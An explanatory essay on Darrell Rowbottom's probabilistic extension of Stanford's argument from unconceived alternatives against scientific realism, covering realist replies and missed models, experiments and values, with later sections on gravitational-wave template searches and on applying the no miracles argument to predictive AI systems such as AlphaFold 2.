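# Darrell Rowbottom's extension of the argument from unconceived alternatives, and its bearing on AI in science

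## Stanford's argument about theories and Rowbottom's version of it

The problem of unconceived alternatives is an argument in the philosophy of science about how far we should believe successful scientific theories. P. Kyle Stanford, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, developed it in a 2001 paper and his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp*. He holds that scientists regularly fail to think of theories that fit their evidence as well as the ones they accept, so a theory's success is weak evidence of its truth. Darrell Rowbottom's *Extending the Argument from Unconceived Alternatives* (*Synthese*, online 2016, print 2019) restates the argument in terms of probability and extends it from theories to other things scientists may fail to think of, such as models and experiments. The paper does not discuss artificial intelligence, which Rowbottom took up later with co-authors.

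Stanford and Rowbottom both argue against scientific realism, the view that well-confirmed scientific theories are typically approximately true, including in what they say about unobservable things such as electrons. Realists often add that science's predictive success would otherwise be a miracle. Anti-realists deny realism or withhold belief in it. Some are instrumentalists, who value theories mainly for what they let us predict, understand and do with observable things. An instrumentalist can trust quantum mechanics completely for building a laser while staying agnostic about whether the theory describes the world correctly.

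An unconceived alternative is a possibility that no scientist has yet thought of, though someone could, whereas an inconceivable one would be beyond human thought. In *Conceiving the Inconceivable*, Buonocore, Margoni and Pero (2023) argue that the strength of Stanford's argument depends on whether scientists could have conceived the missed theories at the time.

### Ruling out the rivals one can think of

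Much scientific reasoning works by elimination. Scientists gather the explanations they can think of, test them, and believe the one that survives. *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation* (Magnus 2009) compares this to a murder in a secluded manor. If we know that one of five suspects did it, and the evidence clears four of them, the fifth is the killer. But this only works if the killer is among the five. Stanford accepts that we can often be sure of this in everyday cases. He doubts that we can be sure of it when the question is what matter consists of or what happened in the remote past, because there we don't have a complete list of the possible explanations.

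Stanford looks to history for evidence that scientists really do miss serious candidate theories, because he does not want to rest his case on a mere possibility. His best-known example is Charles Darwin's theory of heredity, the subject of *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (Stanford 2006).

Darwin proposed that every cell of the body throws off tiny particles, which he called gemmules. As Novick and Scholl describe the theory in *Presume It Not*, the gemmules circulate through the body, multiply by dividing, and collect in the reproductive cells. They pass to the offspring in a dormant state and later direct its growth. On this theory, children resemble their parents because they receive their parents' gemmules, an animal can regrow a lost limb because gemmules travel to the wound, and a trait can skip generations because gemmules can stay dormant. Darwin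 also believed that offspring inherit characteristics their parents acquired during life, and circulating gemmules explained that too.

Darwin missed a family of rival theories. In his own theory, pangenesis, the parent's body produces the child's body. A father's nose, for example, sheds particles that build the child's nose. In the rival theories, both noses have a common cause, hereditary material that the father received from his own parents and passed on. These theories explain the resemblance just as well, and modern genetics is one of them. Darwin's cousin Francis Galton presented him with a common-cause theory, but Darwin still did not grasp that it was a serious contender. Darwin called pangenesis "provisional" in public, but he told the botanist Joseph Hooker privately that if the theory were stillborn, it would some day reappear "begotten by some other father".

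Ruhmkorff (2011) recounts in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* how Galton and the German biologist August Weismann then repeated the mistake with their own theories. Galton did not consider that the effect of one hereditary unit might depend on its relations to others. Weismann did not conceive of a process that would leave a full copy of the hereditary information in every specialised cell.

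Stanford thinks these cases are typical. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, he points to the sequence of Aristotelian, Cartesian, Newtonian and contemporary mechanics. At each stage, he argues, the available evidence also strongly supported the later theories, which nobody had yet thought of. New evidence eventually distinguishes the old theory from its successor, but the same predicament then arises for the successor. Stanford infers that today's scientists are probably missing serious rivals too. He calls this the "new induction" to set it apart from the older pessimistic induction, which is the argument that present theories are probably false because successful past theories were false. Stanford's induction is about scientists, and although our theories may be much better than Darwin's, it is harder to believe that we are more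 imaginative than he was.

### The same problem in terms of probability

Rowbottom finds the step from past to present dubious and thinks the argument is stronger without it. His version starts from confirmation theory, the study of how evidence supports hypotheses. He assumes, for the sake of illustration, that the confirmation of a hypothesis *h* is its probability given the evidence *e* and background information *b*. Bayes's theorem then gives its value, where the upright bar means "given":

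P(h | e, b) = P(h | b) × P(e | h, b) / P(e | b)

P(h | b) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the new evidence. P(e | h, b) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The trouble lies in the denominator, the overall probability of the evidence, which splits into two parts:

P(e | b) = P(h | b) × P(e | h, b) + P(not-h | b) × P(e | not-h, b)

The left-hand part is the theory's share, and the right-hand part is the share of the catch-all, the hypothesis that the theory is false. The catch-all covers every rival, including those nobody has thought of. For *h* to end up highly confirmed, the catch-all's share has to be small.

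It could be small because *not-h* was improbable to begin with. But then *h* would have been probable, and we want experiments to be able to confirm theories that people strongly doubt. Rowbottom's example is the bright spot that the wave theory of light implied at the centre of a round object's shadow. Few expected to find it, but François Arago did. So we can't demand a high prior for *h*, and confirmation has to depend on the remaining term, P(e | not-h, b), which is the probability of the evidence if the theory is false.

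To answer that, we would need to know what all the rival theories predict and how plausible each one is. Rowbottom quotes the philosopher Wesley Salmon, who called the question "utterly intractable" because nobody could answer it without foreseeing which theories scientists will come up with later.

The following example is not from Rowbottom's paper. Suppose *h* is the only theory anyone has proposed. Its prior is 0.2, it gives the evidence a probability of 0.9, and scientists guess that the evidence would have a probability of only 0.05 if *h* were false. Then *h* contributes 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 to P(e), and the catch-all contributes 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. The evidence therefore raises the probability of *h* from 0.2 to 0.18 / 0.22, or about 0.82.

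Now suppose someone thinks of a rival that takes 0.2 of the catch-all's 0.8 and predicts the evidence exactly as well as *h* does. Nothing else changes.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of e | Share of P(e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory h | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| New rival | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Everything else | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The shares now add up to 0.39, and the probability of *h* is 0.18 / 0.39, or about 0.46. Without any new evidence, *h* has gone from probably true to slightly more likely false than true. The guess of 0.05 for the probability of the evidence if *h* is false was too low. Once the rival is included, that probability is about 0.26.

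If probabilities are degrees of belief, then the confirmation of *h* itself dropped when the rival appeared. Many realists prefer to treat confirmation as an objective relation between theory and evidence, which does not change when someone thinks of a new theory. Rowbottom answers that our estimates of confirmation still change, and that we have only those estimates to rely on.

Salmon avoided the catch-all by comparing a theory only with the rivals that scientists have actually conceived. We can calculate this relative confirmation, and it is a sensible guide to which theory to work on next. But a theory can do very well on this measure because its competitors are poor. Rowbottom argues that relative confirmation has no obvious connection with closeness to truth, even if we grant that absolute confirmation does. To infer closeness to truth from relative confirmation, the realist needs grounds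 for thinking that there are no serious unconceived alternatives, meaning rivals that would get a reasonably high prior if someone thought of them.

This is why Rowbottom needs no induction. Stanford has to show that missed rivals probably exist today, and he uses the history as evidence. Rowbottom grants the history but instead asks realists why we should be confident that the confirmation of our theories would not change drastically if we could see all the alternatives. Realists say that well-confirmed theories are typically approximately true, so they need the catch-all's share to be small. If there is no good answer, Rowbottom thinks it is reasonable to deny realism. Whether this puts the burden of proof in the right place is a separate dispute. He notes that some anti-realists face a similar problem, since anyone who says that current theories account for the phenomena in the most elegant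 way possible is also making a claim about theories that nobody has seen.

A realist may want to reply, as the philosopher Philip Kitcher did in 1993, that if someone produces a rival theory, we'll consider whether it is serious enough to threaten our confidence. This seems right as advice to working scientists, but it is weaker as a defence of realism, because it explains why scientists should keep using the best theory they have, which an instrumentalist would also recommend.

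### What realists say in reply

Peter Godfrey-Smith and Patrick Forber replied to Stanford in 2008 that he had drawn a conclusion about science from the failings of individual scientists. Within a few decades, other people found what Darwin, Galton and Weismann had each missed. A community can be good at something even if none of its members is. Today's scientific communities are also far larger and better connected than those of the 1860s, so elimination might work now even if it didn't work then.

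Stanford (2015), in *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science*, responds that modern communities may be worse at this. Before the middle of the nineteenth century, most researchers were amateurs with private money or patrons, and they could follow eccentric ideas without risking their income. Professional scientists depend on the good opinion of their colleagues. After the Second World War, governments began funding research through peer-reviewed proposals, so scientists must now persuade a panel of established experts before they start. Big Science then brought large teams in which junior researchers work on a senior researcher's programme and a failed risky project can hurt everyone's career.

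Stanford cites figures from the US National Institutes of Health, where the median age at which researchers with a PhD first led a grant of their own rose from 36 in 1980 to 42 in 2002. Researchers under 40 won more than half of the competitive awards in 1980 and fewer than 17% in 2003. He also cites an experiment from 2000 in which reviewers rated fictitious studies of conventional treatments above those of unorthodox ones, even though the evidence was equally strong.

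It is not clear how much this proves. The grant figures come from one field in one country, and they record who gets money rather than what anyone manages to think of. Stanford himself admits that it is hard to weigh these changes against the gains in size and diversity. But he doesn't really need things to have got worse. The realist needs communities to have improved so much that they now come close to exhausting the serious possibilities, and neither the size of modern science nor its connectedness shows that.

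Ruhmkorff's objection may be better. The fact that people are bad at spotting tigers does not show that there are tigers around. Similarly, Stanford's cases show that scientists are bad at noticing serious rivals when these exist, but not how many exist now. Stanford's sample is also biased, because he looks at successive theories of the same phenomena, so all but the last were bound to turn out false. If each field has only a few plausible theories, then past failures are good news, because each one leaves fewer to try.

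This weakens the induction, but it does much less damage to Rowbottom's version, since he never claimed that serious unconceived rivals exist. Ruhmkorff concedes that realists have not shown such rivals to be unlikely and still need to give an account of this, which is more or less what Rowbottom asks of them.

Ruhmkorff later objects, in *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*, that nobody can tell where Stanford's argument applies. Stanford wants to doubt fundamental theories while keeping ordinary knowledge and much of science. But if we are bad judges of whether we have considered every possibility, we are also bad judges of which fields have this problem. History doesn't settle it either, because it is unclear whether the failure of nineteenth-century theories of heredity counts against modern genetics, which is so different from them, or against chemistry. Without a way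 to decide such cases, an instrumentalist doesn't know which theories to treat as mere instruments.

Zorzato (2022), in *The Tension between the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives and Epistemic Instrumentalism*, goes further, arguing that common sense is just as vulnerable because it changes along with science, as it did after Copernicus. That would leave Stanford with a general scepticism he does not want. His answer for the simplest cases is that there is no record of people repeatedly discovering serious alternatives to the belief that they had eggs for breakfast.

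Rowbottom avoids part of this objection because he can ask his question about one theory at a time, without identifying which fields are affected. But he may have made the other part worse, because every hypothesis has a catch-all, including everyday ones like the one about the eggs. Stanford uses history to explain why the doubt doesn't extend to everyday beliefs. If Rowbottom borrows that explanation, his argument depends partly on history after all. If he doesn't, he needs another way to keep the doubt from spreading.

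Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don't know can't hurt you*, also objected that Stanford's induction adds nothing new, and called it a red herring. Realists already had to answer the pessimistic induction, and they usually did so by arguing that the parts of old theories responsible for their success survive in later ones. The same answer would deal with missed alternatives, because if later theories keep the successful parts of ours, it hardly matters that we can't imagine those theories now.

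Magnus defends Stanford on this point. To answer Stanford, realists would have to show that present scientists are better than past ones at thinking of alternatives. Some realists answer the older argument by saying that present theories are better tested, but that is not enough here, because testing can only select among theories that someone has proposed. Magnus adds that Stanford's argument, unlike the older one, explains why successful theories kept turning out false: scientists had not thought of the better ones. As for the surviving core, Stanford replies that we can only pick it out in hindsight, so it gives no guidance on which parts of today's theories to believe.

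Magnus only partly agrees with Stanford. He points out that how serious a rival is depends on what people know at the time. In 1785 all the evidence was compatible with special relativity, but a physicist who had somehow heard of it would have been right to treat it as a fantasy. In the numerical example, a rival with a prior of 0.01 instead of 0.2 would lower the probability of *h* only from 0.82 to about 0.79. So a theory that later wins may not have been a serious rival earlier, and some of Stanford's historical cases may be weaker than they look. Magnus concludes that the argument applies case by case, wherever scientists rely on elimination without good reason to think their list of alternatives is complete.

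Novick and Scholl think that in biology such cases are rarer than Stanford supposes. Most of Darwin's colleagues never accepted pangenesis. The critic George Henry Lewes granted that it explained the facts better than earlier attempts, but complained that every element of it was an inference. He and others wanted independent evidence that gemmules existed and could do what Darwin said they did. Novick and Scholl argue that biologists have long held to this standard and that twentieth-century genetics came to meet it. This looks like the most promising route for a realist, since it relies on a particular kind of evidence rather than a general faith in science. It doesn't avoid the catch-all, however, because how much independent evidence confirms the theory of genes depends on how probable that evidence would be if the theory were false. Meeting the standard can still make that probability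 very low in particular cases.

More recent replies also try to shrink the space of rivals. Muntean (2022), in *Thinning the Jungle of "Unconceived Alternatives"*, argues that when scientists expect two theories to unify, the evidence for one rules out many possible alternatives to the other, including alternatives nobody has conceived. That would help the realist if the alternatives ruled out are the ones that would have predicted the evidence well, but the argument also assumes that expected unification is a guide to truth. *Small-r realism* (2026), a draft chapter, sides with something like the realist intuition but treats stating it precisely as a long-standing problem. To meet Rowbottom's challenge, a precise statement would need to include a reason to think that the catch-all's share is small.

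## Observations, models, experiments and values that no one has thought of

Even if a realist found good reason to think that no serious rival theory is missing, scientists would still have to compare the theories they already have. Salmon thought we could make this comparison, but Rowbottom argues that it is shaky because it depends on other things that scientists may not have thought of yet. He discusses eight kinds: observations, models, predictions, explanations, methods, instruments, experiments and values. Depending on the kind, a new idea can change the evidence, the likelihoods or the priors.

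### Ducks, pendulums and tides

What people observe often depends on their theories. Rowbottom imagines a world in which a virus wiped out rabbits in ancient times, and nobody in 1850 has ever seen one. Archaeologists that year are digging up an ancient civilisation in Iberia. On temple walls and in graves they keep finding pictures, all in the same style, that they take to show ducks, so they conclude that ducks had some religious significance. They are a little surprised to find so few duck bones, but perhaps the people let their sacred ducks roam free. Then someone digs up a preserved rabbit, and a young archaeologist proposes that all the pictures show rabbits.

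The paint on the walls hasn't changed, but we could say that the evidence has, from "these people drew ducks" to "these people drew rabbits". We could also say that the evidence is the same and has a new interpretation. Rowbottom doesn't think he has to choose. Either way, the rabbit theory has about the same prior as the duck theory and accounts for the pictures equally well, so the duck theory loses much of its support. It would be awkward for realists to deny that observation depends on theory in this way, since some of them have used the same idea to argue that the line between observable and unobservable things can move.

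Models matter because a theory usually predicts little by itself. To apply Newton's mechanics to a pendulum, physicists need a description of it simple enough to calculate with. The early model ignores friction and the mass of the rod, and assumes the pendulum swings through a small angle in a single plane. Physicists developed less idealised models slowly, and some applications also needed Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, later reformulations of Newton's theory. As a result, Rowbottom says, it was unclear for at least a century after Newton how much the theory could predict.

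Scientists can therefore badly underestimate a likelihood, even for a theory they know well. The numbers in this example are not Rowbottom's. Suppose two theories have equal priors. As far as anyone can tell, the first gives the evidence a probability of 0.3 and the second gives it 0.6, so the odds are 2 to 1 against the first theory. Then someone thinks of a new model, which shows that the first theory really gives the evidence a probability of 0.9. The odds are now 3 to 2 in its favour, although nobody has made a new observation or proposed a new theory.

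A realist could reply that this only works if the leading theory leaves room for a rival to overtake it. Suppose the leading theory already gives the evidence a probability of 0.95. If the two theories had equal priors, even a new model that raised the rival's figure to 1 would only bring them about level. So missing models threaten mediocre theories more than excellent ones, and realists mostly want to defend the excellent ones. But scientists can also overestimate how well the leading theory does.

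This is roughly what happened with the tides. According to the oceanographer David Cartwright, whom Rowbottom quotes, Newton's theory of gravitation explained so much about the tides that British scientists in the eighteenth century saw little point in studying them further. They assumed that Newtonian mechanics could explain the tides in any particular place. But such an explanation requires knowing the local conditions as well as the laws, and they had not thought of all the relevant kinds of condition. Scientists did not think of Kelvin waves, for example, which the Earth's rotation traps against coastlines, until much later. Even for seas of an idealised shape, mathematicians worked on Laplace's equations for the tides for more than a century, until modern computers arrived.

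Rowbottom concludes that eighteenth-century scientists' confidence in Newtonian mechanics about the tides rested largely on faith. It is less clear that this hurts realism, because the theory could in fact handle Kelvin waves, so the scientists were right to trust it even though their grounds were weak. In a 2019 review of *The Instrument of Science*, the book in which Rowbottom reused this material, Brandon makes the related point that the tides are a case of one simple theory and many niggling details, and that how much the details matter depends on whether you want the broad picture or an explanation of a local anomaly.

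### Experiments and values

The evidence scientists have depends on which experiments they have thought of. Some experiments have to wait for an instrument. To measure the average density of the Earth in 1798, long after Newton's death, Henry Cavendish needed a torsion balance, which detects tiny forces by the twisting of a wire. But blind trials needed no special equipment, and people could have run them for centuries before the first recorded example. That came in the late eighteenth century, when commissioners appointed by Louis XVI of France investigated animal magnetism, a supposed healing force.

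The order in which people think of things may matter too. In David Bohm's version of quantum mechanics, particles always have definite positions and their states evolve deterministically. It apparently makes the same predictions as the older Copenhagen interpretation, but physicists had already used the Copenhagen interpretation to predict some of the evidence before Bohm's theory appeared. Some philosophers think that a theory gains more support from predicting a result than from accommodating it afterwards. If they are right, and if Bohm's theory had no higher prior probability than the Copenhagen interpretation, then Rowbottom thinks it was appropriate for physicists to sideline it. But then its reception depended partly on which theory came first. Other philosophers deny that predictions count for more, and Bayes's theorem by itself does not give them extra weight.

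Perhaps an experiment that nobody has thought of could tell the two theories apart. Rowbottom says it would be "the height of arrogance" to be certain that no such experiment exists, and he asks what entitles the realist to think that there *probably* isn't one.

Rowbottom also considers Karl Popper's view that we should judge a theory by how it has done in the most severe tests scientists have been able to design. On one reading of Popper, designing a harder test makes the current verdict irrelevant until someone carries out that test. The physicist Leonard Schiff proposed testing general relativity with an orbiting gyroscope in 1960. The satellite, Gravity Probe B, launched more than forty years later, and its team published the final results in 2011. On this reading, general relativity might therefore have had no valid verdict for half a century. That seems more like a reason to reject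 the reading than to doubt general relativity, though Rowbottom allows that the test may have to be feasible in practice, which would shorten the gap.

Missing experiments also seem less worrying for the realist than missing theories. A serious rival that predicts the existing evidence well lowers the accepted theory's probability, whereas a new experiment could raise or lower it. Gravity Probe B's results, for example, agreed with general relativity. So the expectation that someone will invent new experiments is not, alone, a reason to be less confident in a theory now. It does suggest that our present ranking of theories depends partly on which experiments people happened to think of.

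Values affect the priors. The historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn listed accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness as the virtues of a good theory. If I care more about simplicity and you care more about scope, we may give the same theory different priors. Rowbottom, who calls this part of his argument more speculative, wonders whether there are signs of truth that nobody has recognised yet. But he is willing to accept that Kuhn's list is complete, because people can still reasonably disagree about what counts as simple.

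His example is from astronomy. Ptolemy used equants, which are off-centre points from which a planet's motion looks uniform. Later astronomers could replace them with Tusi couples, pairs of circles that combine to produce motion in a straight line. An astronomer who insists that everything in the heavens moves uniformly around its own centre will probably find the Tusi couple more elegant, while one who just wants fewer circles may prefer the equant. A change in background assumptions can therefore reverse which theory has the higher prior.

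### How much the extension adds

Rowbottom treats the eight kinds in five groups and says that many of them are connected. New models matter mostly because they lead to new predictions, and new instruments and methods matter mostly because they make new experiments possible.

| What is missing | Example | What a new idea can change | Does it work through a new theory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | Ducks and rabbits | The evidence, or its interpretation | Yes |
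| Models and predictions | Pendulums | The likelihood of a known theory | No |
| Explanations | Tides | The likelihood of a known theory | No |
| Experiments, methods and instruments | Torsion balance, blind trials | The evidence | No |
| Values | Equants and Tusi couples | The priors of known theories | No |

The duck example depends on a theory nobody had thought of, and Rowbottom says it matters because it makes missing theories more plausible. (He also mentions observations that need no new theory, such as the appearance of a newly discovered animal, but he doesn't develop this.) The other groups can upset a comparison between theories we already know. This is the main addition to Stanford's argument, because it means relative confirmation is also less secure than Salmon hoped.

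Still, theories that no one has thought of seem to be the most serious problem for realists. Scientists who have misjudged an approximately true theory can find better models and run better experiments, which gives them some chance of correcting the mistake. But if no one has thought of the theory, no amount of work on the known ones will lead scientists to rank it first. So a realist who could show that scientists are unlikely to have missed serious rival theories would have answered the most important part of the challenge, though not all of it.

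### Whether this asks too much of realists

Rowbottom concludes that scientific realism is "unsupported by the available evidence", and that it is less prudent than anti-realist views on which we stay agnostic about how close current theories are to the truth. He says realists must answer these challenges if realism is to become respectable. They can claim that science is getting closer to the truth only if the limits on what we have conceived matter less over time. The claim that current theories are already approximately true requires those limits to be insignificant now, in many different respects.

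Rowbottom asks why we should think it improbable that some unimagined experiment would overturn a theory, which is a reasonable question to put to a realist. It can look unfair because nobody can prove that no such experiment exists, but he isn't asking for proof. Mancini (2020), in a review of *The Instrument of Science*, also takes the book to put the burden of proof on the realist.

Realists also seem able to answer the question, at least in some fields. Ruhmkorff argues in *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* that we may get evidence against plausible missing rivals in the long run of science. The history of tidal science suggests what this could look like. Cartwright says that every improvement in measurement and prediction has led to research into previously hidden details, which supports Rowbottom. But as Rowbottom notes with surprise, Cartwright also thinks that the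 science of the tides on a global scale is nearly complete. If Cartwright is right, scientists can keep having new ideas at one level of detail while the picture at another level stays the same. Realists could look for the same pattern in other fields, but this would support realism only about particular theories, and it would take many such cases to support realism in general.

The worry about general scepticism is harder to answer. Ducks, rabbits and pictures of them are all observable. If a missing idea can undermine what archaeologists say about ducks, the problem isn't confined to unobservable things such as electrons. Instrumentalists need to trust science about observable things, so this should worry them too.

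The archaeologists could retreat to a more cautious description. In an example of Stanford's that Zorzato recounts, an instrumentalist can believe that a certain pattern will show up in mutant fruit flies in the laboratory, and again in their offspring, without believing the genetic explanation for it. In the same way, the archaeologists could believe only that the same figure appears on the temple walls and in the graves, which remains true after someone discovers rabbits. But they wanted to know which animal these people revered, and they can't learn that from the cautious description.

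Rowbottom gives another answer in his book. Brandon quotes him as preferring observations "laden on highly stable folk theories" to those we can interpret only with the help of scientific theories. Brandon asks why we should privilege the theories that natural selection and our tribe have given us, since they are still theories. The obvious reply is that folk theories have changed much less than scientific ones, but this appeals to the historical record, much like Stanford's answer about the eggs. So Rowbottom can probably avoid general scepticism, but only by relying on history more than his argument about confirmation suggests. He would also have to deal with Zorzato's argument that common sense changes as it absorbs science.

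### Agnosticism or cognitive instrumentalism

Rowbottom's *The Instrument of Science* (2019) defends cognitive instrumentalism, which combines three claims. The first is that science makes theoretical progress mainly when it improves our ability to predict or understand observable things. The second is that we should take talk about unobservable things literally only to the extent that it involves observable properties or analogies with observable things. The third is that scientific accounts of unobservable things are probably neither approximately true nor likely to get closer to the truth.

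Most of the support for the claim about progress comes from elsewhere in the book. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Rowbottom starts with the simple, idealised equation for the force on a pendulum's bob and adds the factors it leaves out, one at a time. The result is closer to the truth, but it is often worse for predicting and understanding how pendulums behave. So scientists may prefer the idealised equation for these purposes, even though they know it is less true.

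Electron spin is one of the main examples for the claim about literal meaning. Rowbottom thinks we can take seriously the idea of a tiny thing with mass and charge, but he considers its spin a useful fiction, because an electron that literally rotated would have to do so faster than light to produce what we observe. Brandon objects that physicists never meant "spin" literally. They use the word for a property somewhat like ordinary spinning, and they can believe in that property without believing that electrons rotate.

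The extended argument from unconceived alternatives is the main support for the claim that theories about unobservable things are probably not even approximately true. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, an anti-realist, thinks the argument raises doubts about realism but does not see why it favours instrumentalism over other kinds of anti-realism. The reviewer remains a constructive empiricist, holding that science aims to be right about observable things and that we can accept a theory without believing what it says about unobservable ones. Rowbottom can hardly dismiss the difference as unimportant, because he criticised K. Brad Wray's *Resisting Scientific Realism*, in a review for the same journal, for writing about what "the anti-realist" thinks when anti-realism can take many forms.

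The problem may be worse than the reviewer suggests. Not knowing whether serious rivals are missing is a reason to be unsure whether a theory is approximately true, but it isn't a reason to think that the theory probably isn't. For that stronger conclusion, Rowbottom would need to show that there probably are serious rivals, and that they are good enough to take most of the probability. Stanford relies on his induction for this, but Mancini reports that Rowbottom's book rejects inferences from history to either a high or a low probability of new alternatives. Without such inferences, the argument seems to support the agnosticism of the 2019 paper and not the stronger claim in the book.

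The critics disagree about which of these Rowbottom holds. Brandon takes him to be recommending agnosticism, and thinks that this leaves little difference between his view and a cautious realism. Psillos (2022), in *Re-inflating the Realism-Instrumentalism Controversy*, says that Wray is an agnostic but that Rowbottom has adopted a new "denialism", the view that theoretical entities do not exist, and refers readers to Zorzato and Psillos's *Against Cognitive Instrumentalism* (2020). This label is too strong if it means that Rowbottom denies that there are electrons, since he is willing to talk about tiny things with mass and charge. But saying that a theory is "probably not approximately true" does go beyond agnosticism.

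Psillos also points out that realists agree that theories are useful instruments. Realists think theories are useful because they get the unseen world right, so an instrumentalist has to add that theories are *nothing but* instruments, or at least primarily instruments. In his three-page reply to commentators on *The Instrument of Science* (2023), Rowbottom regrets that the word limit kept him from engaging with every comment. An agnostic has less to defend than an instrumentalist, since an agnostic can accept the whole argument about missing theories, models and experiments without saying that our present theories are probably wrong.

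## What Rowbottom and his co-authors say about computation and AI

Rowbottom's 2019 paper is about what human scientists fail to think of. Computers now do much of the work in many sciences, and since 2022 he has led a project on what this changes, called Philosophy of Contemporary and Future Science. The project runs at Lingnan University in Hong Kong until June 2027, and its other core members are the philosophers André Curtis-Trudel and William Peden. The team asks, for example, how far computer simulations can replace real experiments and which jobs in science we should give to AI.

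Curtis-Trudel, Rowbottom and the physicist Tjonnie Li connect computation with missing ideas in *Computational science and unconceived alternatives* (2025). They use gravitational-wave astronomy as their case and, according to the subtitle, draw lessons both from the field and for it. The field's methods make it easy to see why missing ideas would matter there, but the reasoning below about what astronomers might miss is based on Rowbottom's 2019 argument, not on the 2025 paper.

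### Searching with templates

Gravitational waves are ripples in spacetime. The signals astronomers have detected come from pairs of black holes or neutron stars that spiral together and merge. A passing wave changes the length of a detector's arms by much less than the width of a proton, so the signal is often buried in noise.

The most efficient way to find a gravitational-wave signal in the data is matched filtering. Physicists first compute the waveform they expect from a particular pair of black holes, called a template. A computer then slides the template along the data, multiplies the two together at each moment, and adds up the results. For noise, these products are positive about as often as they are negative, so they mostly cancel, while a real signal of the right shape keeps adding to the total. The computer repeats this for many templates with different masses and spins, and flags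 a candidate when the total is high enough. Researchers therefore have to construct candidate waveforms before they can search for matches, as Patton (2020) points out.

Suppose, for illustration, that a perfect template would give a certain signal a score of 10, and astronomers ignore anything below 8. A template that overlaps with the signal by 95% gives a score of 9.5, so the astronomers find it. If their best template overlaps by only 70%, the score is 7 and they miss it.

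Good templates are hard to make. The philosopher Jamee Elder explains that physicists have no exact solutions of Einstein's equations for two merging black holes, so they rely on approximations and on numerical relativity, which solves the equations step by step on a computer. According to *Embracing Methodological Pluralism*, a talk at the 2026 ESHS/HSS Annual Meeting of historians of science, pen-and-paper methods describe the early part of the spiral accurately but fail near the merger. Numerical relativity can describe the merger, but it takes too much computation to run for every combination of masses and spins. Researchers therefore combine the methods.

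A template can be missing for two reasons. Physicists may have the right theory but not have computed what it predicts for some unusual pair of black holes. Faster computers help with this problem, as they do with the tides. Or nobody may have thought of the right theory, in which case faster computers would only produce more templates from the wrong one. Sampson, Cornish and Yunes (2013), in *Mis-modelling in Gravitational Wave Astronomy*, describe templates as "highly restrictive priors" on the shape of a signal, and warn of the dangers if general relativity does not describe very strong gravity accurately.

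In Rowbottom's 2019 examples, a new model changes how well a known theory accounts for evidence scientists already have. A missing template can keep scientists from noticing the evidence at all, which is worse. A signal that would have counted against general relativity may sit unnoticed in stored data for years.

Elder describes a related circularity. Astronomers have to assume their models are valid to say what produced a signal, but they can only check the models against real mergers by using those same signals. Patton adds that it doesn't seem possible in practice to isolate any one hypothesis in the modelling, so it may be unclear why a template fits badly.

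This doesn't make the detections doubtful. LIGO's *Astrophysical calibration using two exceptional black hole mergers* reports more than 300 signals so far, and it would be strange if templates from a badly wrong theory matched so many. Astronomers also search for any burst of power that appears in separate detectors at once, whatever its shape, and these searches could find a loud signal of an unexpected kind. Weak signals of an unexpected kind are harder to find because astronomers most need templates for weak signals, and the 300 detections don't show how many they have missed.

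### The no miracles argument, with numbers

Rowbottom's work on AI itself starts from the no miracles argument, in which realists appeal to science's predictive success. In *Does the No Miracles Argument Apply to AI?* (2024), Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel argue that people who accept this argument should also believe that successful AI systems represent the world accurately.

They first discard a version of the argument that considers one theory on its own. In this version, a successful theory is probably approximately true because an approximately true theory will probably succeed and other theories probably won't. This commits the base rate fallacy, because it ignores how common approximately true theories are to begin with. Suppose approximately true theories succeed with probability 0.9 and others with probability 0.1, but only 10 theories in 1,000 are approximately true. Then about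 9 of those 10 succeed, and so do about 99 of the other 990. Only about 9 of the 108 successful theories, or 8%, are approximately true.

The realist can't just assume that approximately true theories are more common than this, since that is what the anti-realist disputes. But there may be a way to estimate it. The three authors follow the philosophers Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann, who add one more piece of information, the rate *r* at which theories in a field succeed. If *T* means that a theory is approximately true and *S* means that it succeeds, then:

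P(T) = (r − P(S | not-T)) / (P(S | T) − P(S | not-T))

If the two likelihoods are 0.9 and 0.1, as before, and 30% of theories succeed, then P(T) is (0.3 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1), or 0.25. Out of 100 theories, 25 are approximately true, and on average 22.5 of those 25 succeed. The other 75 add 7.5 successes. A successful theory therefore has a 22.5 / 30 = 0.75 chance of being approximately true, even though most theories fail.

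This is an improvement, because scientists can at least gather evidence about how often theories succeed. But it still assumes that the theories whose record we know are a fair sample of the field. The authors note that the sample leaves out future and unconceived theories, so the realist has to hope that these would have a similar record.

### Extending the argument to AlphaFold 2

Rowbottom and his co-authors get the AI version by replacing theories with predictive AI systems and approximate truth with accurate representation. An AI system will probably succeed if it represents its target accurately and probably fail if it doesn't. Given a suitable success rate among such systems, a successful one probably represents its target accurately.

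Accuracy has to replace truth because a neural network doesn't contain sentences that could be true or false. Rowbottom and his co-authors point out that a map doesn't either, but it can still be accurate, and we can learn from it how long the Nile is. They treat truth as a special case of faithful representation.

It is harder to explain why anything inside a network is *about* the world. Many philosophers think that a scientific model represents something only because scientists intend it to. Rowbottom and his co-authors reply that something can be about the world without anyone intending it to be. On the leading naturalistic theories of the mind, brain states are about things because of their causes, structure or function, and a network's states could be about things in the same way.

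A third worry is that nobody can point to a theory inside a network. But ordinary predictions don't come from a theory alone either, as in the pendulum example. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier used oddities in the orbit of Uranus to work out where to look for Neptune, which was then undiscovered. Besides Newton's laws, he needed estimates of masses, idealised planets, mathematical approximations and the Titius–Bode law, a rule about the spacing of planets that is far from true in general. Rowbottom and his co-authors conclude that the no miracles argument should apply to everything that goes into a prediction, taken together, which can include whatever a network uses.

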